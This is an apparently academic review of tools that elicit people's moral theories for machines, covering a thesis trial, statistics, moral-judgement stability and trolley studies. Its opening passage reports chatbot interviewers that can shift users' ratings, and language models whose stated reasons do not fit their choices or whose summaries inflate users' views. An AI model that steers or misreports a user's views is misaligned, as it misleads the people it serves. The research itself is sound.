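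The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them. The neutral conversations might not reveal this drift, because high and low ratings could cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their chatbot was trying to persuade people, so the results show what a biased interviewer could do, not what a neutral one normally does.

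Li and colleagues checked whether ordinary interviews influenced people's answers and found no effect. People who had talked to GPT-4 about stealing bread answered "yes" to each test question about as often as people who had only written down their views. This is reassuring, but the proportions could also match if the interviewer made some people stricter and others more lenient.

A model can have moral leanings even without secret instructions. Kasat and Singh (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, scored language models' answers to moral dilemmas by Kohlberg's stages. Most of the answers fell into the two highest stages, whereas the law-and-order stage is the most common among people. Some models also gave reasons that did not fit the action they chose. If such a model summarises an interview, it may turn "you just don't do that to people" into a statement about universal dignity. The user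 may accept the grander version because it sounds good. Rest's meaningless items were meant to detect this behaviour. The underestimate of tradition that Yun and colleagues found could also lead a model to overlook people who believe in divine commands.

Designers can limit this influence by giving the interviewer less freedom. They could write several follow-up cases for each kind of reason and let the model choose only which one to use, perhaps by picking the case expected to be most informative, as in active learning. Su and colleagues' results suggest that fixed questions would reduce accuracy only slightly. Another model could then classify the user's answers without seeing the interviewer's comments, and the summary could quote the user wherever possible. The tool should also repeat a few of its prepared cases after the interview. If the user's verdicts have changed, it should ask why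 before storing anything, because the user may have thought harder about the case or may only have followed the interviewer.

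## A trial of three elicitation tools

Seakgwa tried all three prototypes on volunteers: the questionnaire; the value-scenario tool, which asked people to rate everyday wrongs set in an imaginary future; and the principle-matching tool, which asked them to match principles to cases. Seakgwa describes the thesis as the first study to compare different ways of eliciting moral theories by computer.

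The volunteers came from two computer science courses at the University of Cape Town and from an online group for philosophers in South Africa. Forty people began, and the software randomly assigned each to one tool. Thirteen gave up or failed attention checks, and another seven did not complete the survey that followed. That left 17 computing students and three people from the philosophers' group, two of whom specialise in moral philosophy.

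Each person used their tool, saw the label it gave them, and then took the survey. In it, they described their own ethical outlook, judged seven new scenarios, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a plain statement of each theory. If a tool had correctly identified a person's theory, its scores should have matched that person's answers.

People saw their label before the checks began, and reported it in the survey before they described their outlook. Because of this order, anyone who knew what the label meant could have shifted their answers towards it, or away from it if they disliked it.

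### Labels and usability

| | Questionnaire | Value scenarios | Principle matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Labelled utilitarian | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Labelled deontologist | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Labelled egoist | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Labelled divine command theorist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability score | 79.2 | 71.4 | 73.1 |

The tools labelled 12 of the 20 people utilitarians. That is a high proportion, since only about a quarter of the people in Kahane and colleagues' much larger samples scored above the midpoint of the Oxford scale. Some of the excess probably comes from the scoring errors described earlier. But when these volunteers rated the plain statements, they also agreed most with the utilitarian ones, with an average rating of 3.25, compared with 2.55 for deontology, 2.05 for egoism and 1.70 for divine command theory.

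The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale, which turns ratings of ten statements into a score from 0 to 100. All three tools score above 68, the threshold Seakgwa uses for acceptable usability, and the differences between them are well within what chance would produce. Only people who finished everything gave a rating, so if bored users abandoned the questionnaire, which is the longest of the three tools, its score leaves out their opinions. The thesis does not report how many people began each tool. Chance could also explain the uneven groups, since randomly assigning 20 people would leave one of the three tools with three or fewer a little under one time in five.

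The usability statements may also have been flawed. The thesis prints one of them twice, and the last combines "I felt very confident using the prototype" with a complaint about how much there was to learn. A participant who agreed with only one half would have had no good answer.

### Comparing labels with the statements people accepted

A simple way to check a label is to see whether the person agreed more with the statement of that theory than with the other three. The thesis prints everyone's ratings, so it is possible to count:

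| | Labelled theory rated highest | Tied for highest | Another theory rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value scenarios | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Principle matching | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **All three tools** | **10** | **5** | **5** |
| Calling everyone a utilitarian | 7 | 5 | 8 |

The last row is a program that asks no questions and labels everyone "utilitarian". The tools got three more matches than it did. They gave eight people a different label, which turned four misses into matches and one match into a miss, and made no difference for the other three. A split at least as uneven as four to one would happen by chance more than a third of the time.

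In defence of letting users choose a theory, Seakgwa suggests that even if people only lean towards one, a machine that detects the leaning might suit them better than a machine with a single theory built in. Seakgwa notes that nobody has tested this. The counts above are about the closest the trial comes to a test, and they are compatible with a modest advantage or with none.

The two moral philosophers are a better test in one respect, because they could describe their own views in the terms that the tools use. One used the value-scenario tool and called themselves "something like a rule utilitarian who is quite permissive". The other used the principle-matching tool and reported a utilitarian form of virtue ethics or ethics of care. Both tools gave the label "utilitarian", the nearest available. But the value-scenario tool gave that label to five of its nine users, and the principle-matching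 tool to four of its eight. Assigning labels at random in those proportions would label both philosophers "utilitarian" 28% of the time.

### Two significant correlations

Seakgwa's main test correlates the tools' scores with the statement ratings and the scenario verdicts. Of the 20 ordinary correlations in the thesis, two are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if none of the measures were related, we would expect about one of the 20 to reach that level by chance. If the tests were also independent, two or more would reach it about 26% of the time.

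One of the two is a correlation of exactly 1.00, based on three people, between the questionnaire's divine command scores and verdicts on the divine command scenarios. Two of them had identical scores (8.89% on the questionnaire and 20% on the scenarios), while the third scored higher on both (37.78% and 90%). These three people make only two points on a graph, and a straight line can always pass through two points, so the correlation had to be either 1 or −1. The tiny *p*-value is therefore meaningless. The result shows only that the person who scored higher on one measure also scored higher on the other.

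The same thing happens when Seakgwa recalculates the correlations separately for people with each label. For the two people the principle-matching tool labelled deontologists, the correlation is 1.00 with one check and −1.00 with the other. A correlation calculated from only two people is always 1.00 or −1.00 if their scores differ, so the equal sizes are not the hint of a real psychological trait behind both that the thesis takes them to be.

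The other significant result comes from the nine users of the value-scenario tool. The formula's predicted approval of sacrifice correlated at 0.80 with their agreement with the utilitarian statement (*p* is about 0.01). This relationship could be real, but the correlation depends partly on user 22, whose recorded sanctity score is impossible and does not fit the label. If the label is right and the sanctity score is the only error, the correlation falls to 0.66 or lower and is no longer significant. The same predictions were also almost unrelated to the utilitarian scenario verdicts (a correlation of 0.17).

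For egoism and divine command theory, the value-scenario tool has no single score, so Seakgwa used multiple correlation, which finds the combination of several scores that best predicts an outcome. The four results look respectable:

- 0.56 for the egoism statement and 0.86 for the egoism scenarios
- 0.75 for the divine command statement and 0.50 for the divine command scenarios

With so few people, though, some combination will always fit fairly well. If *k* scores are unrelated to the outcome among *n* people, the square of the multiple correlation still averages

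$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

The divine command calculation uses four scores for nine people. If the scores were random numbers, the squared multiple correlation would average 4/8, which corresponds to a multiple correlation of about 0.71. The egoism calculation effectively uses five scores, so its corresponding value is about 0.79. Some of the tool's four results are above these values and some are below.

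### Which tool did best

The trial cannot rank the tools. Seakgwa compares the two significant correlations using Fisher's *z* test and finds no significant difference (*p* = 0.31). But the test divides by the number of people minus three, which is zero for the questionnaire. It also converts a correlation of exactly 1 into infinity. Seakgwa warns that the samples are smaller than the test normally requires, but with three people the test cannot give a valid result.

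Seakgwa tentatively ranks the value-scenario tool first because none of its correlations ran in the wrong direction, compared with two for the questionnaire and three for the principle-matching tool. But half of the value-scenario tool's results were multiple correlations, which can never be negative. Seakgwa also goes too far in the thesis abstract by calling the tools equally inaccurate, because the trial found no difference between them but could have missed a very large one.

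According to a calculation in the thesis, a tool needs about seven users for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.9, and about 14 for a correlation of 0.7. By the same formula, it needs 47 users for a correlation of 0.4 and 85 for 0.3. A group of three, eight or nine people would nearly always miss a correlation like the 0.35 that Kahane and colleagues found between the Oxford scale and the same statement of utilitarianism.

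### Comparing the two checks with each other

The most informative result in the thesis is about whether people who agreed with a theory also gave the verdicts it recommends, not about the tools. Seakgwa could check this because all 20 people rated the same statements and judged the same scenarios. The intervals below show which true correlations are reasonably compatible with each result.

| Theory | Correlation between statement and scenarios | 95% interval |
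|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | 0.67 | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| Egoism | 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.74 |
| Deontology | 0.04 | −0.41 to 0.47 |
| Utilitarianism | −0.04 | −0.47 to 0.41 |

For utilitarianism and deontology, the two checks are almost unrelated in this sample, which limits what any tool could have achieved. Even a perfect prediction of who accepts the utilitarian statement would have given Seakgwa almost no information about who gives utilitarian verdicts in these scenarios.

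The intervals are wide enough to include a weak link, such as the correlation of 0.27 that Kahane and colleagues found between the utilitarian statement and the greater-good dilemmas. A strong link is unlikely, because even at the top of the intervals, agreement with a statement would account for only about 17% of the variation in the utilitarian verdicts and 22% in the deontological ones.

Divine command theory did much better. Thirteen people gave its statement the lowest possible rating. The four who rated the statement 3 or higher averaged 8.25 out of 10 on the theory's scenarios, while everyone else averaged 3.8. That is a large difference, though it depends on only four people.

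None of these four received the divine command label. The clearest case was a person who used the value-scenario tool, rated the divine command statement 5 and every other statement 2, and scored 10 out of 10 on the matching scenarios. The tool labelled this person a deontologist, perhaps because its threshold for authority was unreachable.

User 17 of the questionnaire is another of the four. Correcting the arithmetic moved divine command theory into first place for this user. The user's score of 9 out of 10 on the divine command scenarios supports the correction, but the user rated the utilitarian statement 5 and the divine command statement 4.

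### Weak scenarios

One likely reason for the near-zero correlations is that some of the scenarios do not test the theory they are scored for. People rated how wrong each of these acts would be:

| Act | Scored for | How well it tests the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a killer about where your colleague lives | Deontology | Poorly. Many deontologists think the duty to protect a life outweighs the duty not to lie |
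| Pushing someone off a footbridge to save five | Utilitarianism or deontology, depending on the rating | Partly. It measures willingness to sacrifice someone, which is only one part of utilitarianism |
| Asking a genie for unlimited wealth instead of an end to world poverty | Utilitarianism | Poorly. Nearly everyone except an egoist could call this wrong |
| Going to a concert after promising to attend a friend's event | Egoism | Partly. A long-run egoist might keep the promise to keep the friend |
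| Ignoring a mugging in order to win a marathon and a million rand | Egoism | Fairly well, although a utilitarian might plan to give the prize away |
| Worshipping an idol to avoid losing a finger | Divine command theory | Well, for believers who accept the commandment against it |
| Taking the Lord's name in vain to get your dream job | Divine command theory | Well, for the same kind of believer |

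The thesis's appendix labels the last scenario a test of egoism, but according to the main text, each of these theories has two scenarios, so Seakgwa probably scored the last one for divine command theory.

Utilitarianism and deontology each have only one scenario of their own. They share the footbridge case, where a rating below 3 counts towards utilitarianism and any other rating towards deontology, so a one-point difference in a single answer can move the credit from one theory to the other. The two theories with the weakest scenarios are also the two with correlations near zero, and the theory with the most direct scenarios has the highest correlation.

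People can choose a principle consistently and still give verdicts that depart widely from it. Three users of the principle-matching tool chose the utilitarian principle for all six of its cases, yet scored only 3, 4 and 5 points out of 9 on the utilitarian scenarios. (The thesis gives slightly different percentages for this tool because it divides the points by the wrong maximums.) These users may not judge by the principle they chose, or its gentle wording may have attracted them. The scenarios may also explain the low scores, since a real utilitarian would have had trouble scoring much higher.

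### What could explain the results

Software faults affected the tools. A bug saved one answer twice, so Seakgwa had to discard one response from each user of the questionnaire and the value-scenario tool. One value scenario also appeared only in part. Seakgwa argues that these faults cannot be the main explanation, because the statements and scenarios were unaffected and still disagreed with each other. This argument is good and also applies to the errors in the tools' scoring rules. Something else must have been wrong too, though the tools might have done better without the faults.

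The small sample explains why so few results were significant and why some correlations were in the wrong direction, but it does not fully explain why the results differed so much between theories. The same 20 people's answers gave a correlation of 0.67 for one theory and −0.04 for another, so evidently not all of them were answering carelessly.

The scales may also work less well in South Africa than where researchers developed them. This possibility remains open because the trial covered only one country and Seakgwa did not record or control for cultural background. The checks may have the same problem, because the utilitarian statement and the footbridge case come from the same research tradition as the scales.

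Seakgwa thinks the most likely explanation is that people without philosophical training do not have one preferred moral theory. Part of the evidence is Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.63 for the two divine command scenarios and 0.45 for the two egoism scenarios. Both are below the usual minimum of 0.7, which Seakgwa takes to mean that people answered inconsistently.

But alpha is nearly always low when there are only two questions. A value of 0.45 implies a correlation of about 0.29 between the two egoism scenarios, and ten scenarios that correlated equally well would have an alpha of about 0.80. Alpha also depends on how much people's answers differ. If twenty convinced egoists all gave identical answers, alpha would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Alpha is therefore a poor test of whether any one person follows a theory. The questionnaire's alpha for the Oxford scale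 was −1.42, with an interval from −10.76 to 0.94, which shows only that three people are too few to estimate it.

The checks could have disagreed because people hold no single theory, or because the utilitarian and deontological scenarios are poor tests, even for people who hold a theory firmly. The trial does not show which explanation is right, and some respondents may have held a theory that was not among the four. The pattern across theories gives a slight reason to suspect the scenarios first. But people with settled views about God may have no settled view on whether results matter more than rules, which would produce the same pattern.

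Seakgwa also wanted to find out which tool was the most reliable, but nobody took any of the tests twice, so the trial provides no evidence about whether a person's label would stay the same over time. Seakgwa does not seem to have published a later paper on the trial, and the thesis's first suggestion for further work is to repeat it on a larger sample.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

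A larger version of the same trial would give more precise numbers but would still not show whether the scenarios or the people caused a mismatch. To find out, a researcher needs some participants whose theory is already known, such as utilitarian and Kantian philosophers and religious believers who think God's commands determine right and wrong. If a tool cannot identify these participants' theories, or if they do not give their theory's verdicts in the new scenarios, the materials are at fault. If the tool and the scenarios work for them but not for the general public, the materials are probably sound and the mismatch comes from the public.

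About 50 people of each kind would be enough to measure a success rate of 80% to within 11 percentage points. Sincere ethical egoists might be too rare to fill a group, in which case the tool's egoism label would remain unproven.

A trial with the general public needs a larger group. Eighty-five people are enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 in one test. With four theories and two checks, each tool requires eight tests, and dividing the 5% error rate among them raises the number of people needed to 137. Comparing tools would take even more people, about 276 per tool to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.5 if each person used only one tool. Having everyone use all three tools in random order would usually require fewer people, and would also show whether the tools give the same person the same label.

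Three hundred people who complete the first session would therefore be a reasonable target. Half of Seakgwa's volunteers dropped out, so the researcher should recruit about 600. Everyone should repeat the tools and the checks at least a month later, and even if a third failed to return, 200 would remain. The software should not reveal any labels until after the second session. Each theory should have at least five or six scenarios, and philosophers who hold the theory should first agree on the verdicts. The researcher should fix the scoring rules in advance and compare their results with those of a program that gives everybody the most common label.

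| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The tool mislabels people whose theory is known | The tool's questions or scoring are at fault |
| The tool labels them correctly, but they give the wrong verdicts in the new scenarios | The scenarios are at fault |
| Both work for them, but members of the public change labels within a month | Most people have no stable theory for a machine to store |
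| Members of the public keep their labels, but the labels do not predict their verdicts | People endorse a theory without judging by it |
| The labels last and predict new verdicts better than the most common label does | Many people are close enough to one of the four theories for the label to be useful |

Running the trial in both South Africa and a country where researchers developed the scales would also test the cultural explanation. Each country would need its own groups of people with known theories, since a scenario that identifies American Kantians might not identify South African ones.

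## Whether answers are stable and predict what people do and want

A stored label is useful to a machine's owner only if the owner would give much the same answers next month and wants the machine to act on them. It would also help to know whether people behave as their answers suggest when the stakes are real. Nobody took any of Seakgwa's tools twice, but other researchers have studied all three questions, mostly with sacrificial dilemmas and choices between patients.

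### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart, changing only the characters' names the second time. Participants rated whether the character should sacrifice one person to save five, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not").

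In an average dilemma, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. The rate was 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs, and 20% for the one about a switch that sends poisonous gas towards one worker instead of five. People who crossed moved by 3.56 points on average, so many of them made more than a small shift around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts. Some studies classify people as utilitarians or deontologists by a single dilemma, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one person in seven would get a different label the following week.

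Most of these reversals do not look like the result of reflection, though people don't always know why they changed an answer. If people had thought about the cases and found better reasons, the reversals might be harmless, and the new verdicts should usually last. To test whether they did, 241 of the participants answered a third time. The odds of a reversal between the second and third sessions were about five times as high if the person had already reversed their verdict between the first two. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a case or discussing it, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

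The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66, which is typical for moral questions. Among the earlier results that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected, the retest correlation was 0.44 for Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview. For the five parts of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Those studies used different people and different intervals, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that replacing dilemmas with general statements would not solve the problem of unstable answers.

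Asking people how much a question matters to them morally might help a little in identifying which answers are stable. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) reports that attitudes are more stable when people see them as having a moral basis. A tool could give less weight to answers to questions the user regards as mere preference.

### Ten sessions of kidney choices

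It takes more than two sessions to find out whether an answer that changed once keeps changing. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked Americans to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared every time with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. In the larger of two studies, 52 of the 82 people recruited gave enough answers to analyse.

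Three of the six comparisons were easy, and participants made their usual choice in them at least 99% of the time. The other three divided the participants. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and is underweight, while the second would gain 20 years, has no dependents and is obese. Choices split 53% to 47%, and the average participant made their usual choice 86.4% of the time. The averages for the other two were 85.8% and 87.9%. Only five of the 52 participants always gave the same answers to all six comparisons.

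These percentages make answers look more stable than they are, because even someone who tosses a coin every time can't score below 50%. If a person makes their usual choice 86% of the time, the probability that two of their answers picked at random differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. Some participants were much steadier than others, and allowing for this spread lowers the figure to roughly one pair in five. This figure is more relevant for a tool that asks once and then acts on the answer.

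Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the comparison just described. This suggests that people waver when a case is close. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to calculate a score for each patient. In the three divisive comparisons, answers were more stable the further apart the two patients' scores were (correlation 0.43).

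Part of that correlation may come from the method itself, since the repeated answers also help to determine the weights. Someone who chose each patient half the time will tend to get weights that give the two patients equal scores. This doesn't affect the longer response times, so the explanation is still plausible. It is a problem for active learning, which looks for close cases and would therefore collect the least stable answers.

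A close case can also leave a person indifferent. If Sipho (an invented user) thinks two patients have equally good claims, he may choose one today and the other tomorrow without having changed his view. Boerstler and colleagues accept this possibility but add that the patients are not indifferent to which of them is chosen. A machine should at least record that Sipho regards the case as a tie, instead of treating his choice as a considered preference.

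Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of the pairs. The figure was 88.6% for an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules without error, so about half of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. The rest suggests that the way people decide changes somewhat from day to day.

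Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of the pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person. The comparison is unfair because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each. With equally little data, the models of different people would probably have agreed less, widening the gap.

### Noise, a change of mind and an unstable theory

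A person's answer can change because of noise, because they have adopted a new view, or because they have no settled view. A tool should respond differently in each case. In this invented example, three users answer the same three questions in four sessions. "U" means an answer fits utilitarianism, and "K" means it fits Kantianism.

| User | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Likely explanation |
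|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imran | UUU | UKU | UUU | UUK | Noise |
| Joy | UUU | UUU | KKK | KKK | A change of mind |
| Kobus | UUU | KKK | UUU | KKK | An unstable theory |

Imran's two odd answers were on different questions and did not last, so averaging his answers gives the right label. Joy's answers all changed together and stayed changed. Averaging would describe her as half utilitarian, which she has never been, so the tool should use her recent answers. Kobus has the same totals as Joy, but no label would fit him for more than a week.

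Asking a question twice in one session helps to measure noise, since a person's outlook is unlikely to change in twenty minutes. The larger study by Boerstler and colleagues did this, as did another kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which repeated six comparisons within and across sessions. If a user contradicts herself on 10% of repeats within a session and 12% across sessions, nearly all of her inconsistency is noise. If the second figure were 30%, something that changes more slowly would also be contributing. Users may remember their earlier answers, so the within-session figure will tend to be too low.

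A person's single verdicts can be noisy even when their overall profile is stable. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, questioned 122 adults in two sessions, and their average verdicts on five dilemmas correlated at 0.66 between the sessions. In two larger groups, of 130 and 327 people, each person made 32 judgements across eight contexts known to make people more or less utilitarian. The contexts affected the answers, but people who were more utilitarian than others in one context tended to be so in the rest. When Helzer and colleagues combined many answers, consistency was nearly perfect.

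This is what we should expect from averaging. If the answers to any two questions correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* answers is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

According to the Spearman–Brown formula, if *r* is 0.3, five answers have a combined reliability of 0.68 and 32 answers have a combined reliability of 0.93. Reliability rises because the noise in different answers tends to cancel out, while the tendency they share adds up.

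A stable ranking still does not guarantee a stable label. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve in both sessions and that a tool divides people at the average. If the two sets of scores correlate at *r*, the share of people who change label is

$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.66, 27% of people change label, and at 0.93, 12% still do. Most people who change are close to the dividing line, which is another reason to withhold a label when the leading theory is only slightly ahead. The profile Helzer and colleagues measured also covers only the utilitarian answers to their cases, and a person could be consistently willing to accept sacrifices without believing that everyone counts equally.

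### Order, wording and answers people never gave

The order of questions can change people's answers. People who have just refused to push a man off a footbridge are more likely to object to throwing the switch, apparently because they want to treat similar cases alike. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether professional philosophers resist such effects. The order of the cases influenced the philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of two comparison groups, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, the effects persisted even when philosophers were encouraged to reflect before answering.

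The effect on principles matters most for elicitation. If a philosopher's support for the doctrine of double effect depends partly on which trolley case came first, an untrained user may also accept or reject a plain statement of a theory because of the question before it. A researcher who uses philosophers to check a tool should therefore ask them which theory they hold before showing them any cases.

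Most studies of order and wording compare separate groups, so they can't show how many people would change their answer. Suppose 40% of one group approve of an act under one wording and 50% of another group approve under a different wording. This could mean that 10% of people would switch from disapproving to approving, or that 40% would switch that way and 30% the other way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested the same people under different wordings and concluded that some moral judgements are less reliable than they had seemed.

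In six studies with 719 participants, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues showed that the way a researcher asks can change which of two acts people judge to be morally better. Two of Seakgwa's prototypes use ratings and the third uses choices, so they could give the same person different labels even if that person's views were stable.

People may also defend a view they never expressed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked people to rate moral statements on a paper survey rigged with a magic trick. When participants turned back to explain their answers, two of the statements had been reversed, so their ratings of those statements now expressed the opposite of their views. Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one of the two changes. Many argued coherently for the position they had rejected a few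 minutes earlier, an effect called choice blindness.

Because of choice blindness, a user's approval of a summary is weak evidence that the summary is correct. If the model misreports a user's view, the user may accept the mistake and defend it fluently. Instead of asking for approval, the tool could put one deliberate error into the summary, tell the user that one line is wrong, and ask which. A user who can't find the error probably hasn't checked the other lines either.

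A tool can repeat a few questions within a session, and ask the full set again in a new order at least a week later. If the answers in both sessions clearly favour the same theory, it can store the label. If the answers have changed in no clear pattern, it should ask more questions. If many answers have shifted in the same direction, it should ask the user what has changed and check again later before storing anything.

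### Mice, people and electric shocks

Stable answers may still predict conduct poorly. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students into a laboratory where a machine was apparently about to give five mice a very painful electric shock. A student could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse instead. The students did not know that the shocks were fake. Other students from the same population only read about the situation and said what they would do.

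In the real version, 84% of students pressed the button, while 66% of those given the imagined version said they would. Students' answers to standard sacrificial dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed it in the real version. A summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, reports that students who preferred to reason from outcomes were more likely to say they would press the imagined button, and felt less doubt about it. This preference was unrelated to what students did in the real version.

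One objection is that mice are not people. In the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*, the researchers reply that the moral conflict is the same and that students' empathy for animals did not affect the results. This reply does not fully answer the objection for a tool based on Genet, because Genet's Kantian record counts only humans and Kant's rule against using others as mere means covers persons. A Kantian could therefore consistently refuse to push a man off a footbridge but shock one mouse to spare five.

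Plunkett and Greene (2019) questioned the purpose of the comparison, arguing that trolley dilemmas are better suited to studying how people think than to predicting behaviour. This may justify using the dilemmas in psychology, but it does not justify using them in an elicitation tool, which has to help predict decisions outside the test. Bostyn and colleagues replied to critics in 2019 and maintained that people respond differently to real and imagined dilemmas.

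Unreliable measurement explains part of the weak link. If a dilemma score and a real decision have reliabilities of *r<sub>x</sub>* and *r<sub>y</sub>*, the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_x\, r_y}$$

If we assume reliabilities of 0.66 for the dilemmas and 0.5 for a single button press, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.29. One decision per student is weak evidence of how students behave, so a study of this kind can easily miss a modest link between their answers and their behavior.

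Bostyn and his colleagues later ran a version with human victims. As Bostyn describes it in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, three people sit with electrodes on their wrists, and two of them are about to receive a painful shock. The participant can do nothing or redirect the shock to the third person. An early report, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, lists 438 participants. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. Neither the participants' distance from the people at risk nor those people's sex had a significant effect.

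That is better evidence for elicitation than the mouse study, because the victims are people and each participant decided twice. About a third of the participants chose differently the second time, mostly to spread the harm fairly. This was not inconsistent, because somebody had already been shocked by then. A utilitarian who counts only the total harm would shock the single person both times. Someone who thinks it is another person's turn is applying a principle of fairness. A tool made up of one-off cases would not detect that principle, and a researcher could mistake the second choice for noise in a retest.

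A person's conduct does not settle which theory they hold, however, because they may believe that they ought to give away money and fail to do it. They then behave like an egoist but feel a regret that an egoist would not. If a tool's label disagrees with what a user does, either the tool is wrong or the user falls short of their own standards, and only the user's own judgement of the act can help to tell which. Such gaps seem likely, since an earlier study that Bostyn and colleagues cite found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in an imagined one.

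A tool can include real choices if the stakes are small. It could let users keep a small payment or give some of it to charity, then ask whether they did the right thing. It could also ask about past conduct, such as the last time they broke a promise, and whether they would want a machine to have stopped them. Once in use, the machine could describe its first few decisions and ask whether the user accepts them. Those answers concern real events in the user's home, so they are probably more informative than answers to more trolley cases.

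### A person's own theory and the theory they want a machine to follow

A correct account of someone's moral theory does not settle what their machine should do. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) report six online studies of self-driving cars. Participants approved of utilitarian cars, which would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, and wanted others to buy them. But they preferred for themselves a car that protects its passengers at all costs, and they opposed laws that would enforce the utilitarian design.

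An elicitation tool that used questions about what is right would tend to label these people utilitarians, and their cars would then sacrifice them if utilitarianism required it. Questions about which car they want would give a result closer to egoism. Neither answer is a mistake, because the first is a judgement about how cars in general should behave and the second is about the car that will carry the user's children.

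In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people choose to have the car ignore features such as age and sex, an option the original Moral Machine survey did not offer. Most people chose it. A program that learns from forced choices between the young and the old may therefore learn preferences that respondents would not want any car to act on.

People may also apply different standards to machines and humans. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) described a trolley-style dilemma in which either a human or a robot had to decide. People expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person to save the others, and blamed it more if it did not. A 2016 study from the same group found the pattern again, with people blaming a human more for acting and a robot more for doing nothing, but only when a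 picture showed a mechanical-looking robot. The difference disappeared when the robot looked human.

If this result is right, a user who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may still want a household robot to accept some sacrifices. The robot's appearance might also influence what the user asks of it, although appearance doesn't affect what is right. A tool should show users the actual robot before asking how the robot should behave.

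What people want may also depend on the machine's role. In studies of human agents, Everett and colleagues (2018) found that people consistently preferred and trusted those who refuse to do harm for the greater good. People also preferred a friend or spouse who is not strictly impartial, but they did not have this preference for political leaders. It is unclear whether people think of a care robot as more like a spouse or a public official. If they think of it as more like a spouse, even a committed utilitarian might not want the robot to follow utilitarianism.

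With robot design in mind, Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, in *When I Choose for You*, asked participants to choose between deontological and utilitarian actions on another person's behalf. Participants chose the deontological action more often in dilemmas about personal relationships. People may therefore apply a different moral theory when they act for others, as the machine would, than when they decide for themselves.

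The tool therefore has to ask several questions about the same case. Amahle, an invented mother of two, gives these answers about a car that can save five pedestrians by crashing into a wall.

| Question | Amahle's answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| If a driver is alone, is it right for her to hit the wall? | Yes | The theory she holds is close to utilitarianism |
| Should your own car hit the wall when your children are in it? | No | She wants her car to put her family first |
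| Should other people's cars hit the wall? | Yes | She wants a utilitarian rule for everybody else |

Genet can store the wish behind Amahle's second answer as egoism with the family as the agent, although Amahle would reject egoism as an account of right and wrong. But the tool should not switch to that label automatically. Her third answer conflicts with her second, and her first may also differ from her second because the passengers changed. The tool could ask about a car with her children in it and a car with someone else's, then show her the conflict. She may decide that her car should follow the rule she wants for others. Or she may decide that she has a special duty to her children, in which case common-sense morality may describe her better than either label.

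### How people reach kidney decisions

Interviews show how easily people confuse these questions. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Each person discussed which features of a patient matter and then chose between patients in three comparisons. The first comparison set two features the person cared about against each other. The other two came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers.

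Most people simplified the problem by dropping features they thought irrelevant and ignoring small differences. They then either relied on the most important remaining feature or gave each patient points. Ten of the 20 participants treated some features in a way that a simple weighted sum cannot capture. One participant treated having two dependents the same as having one, reasoning that the suffering would be enormous either way. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

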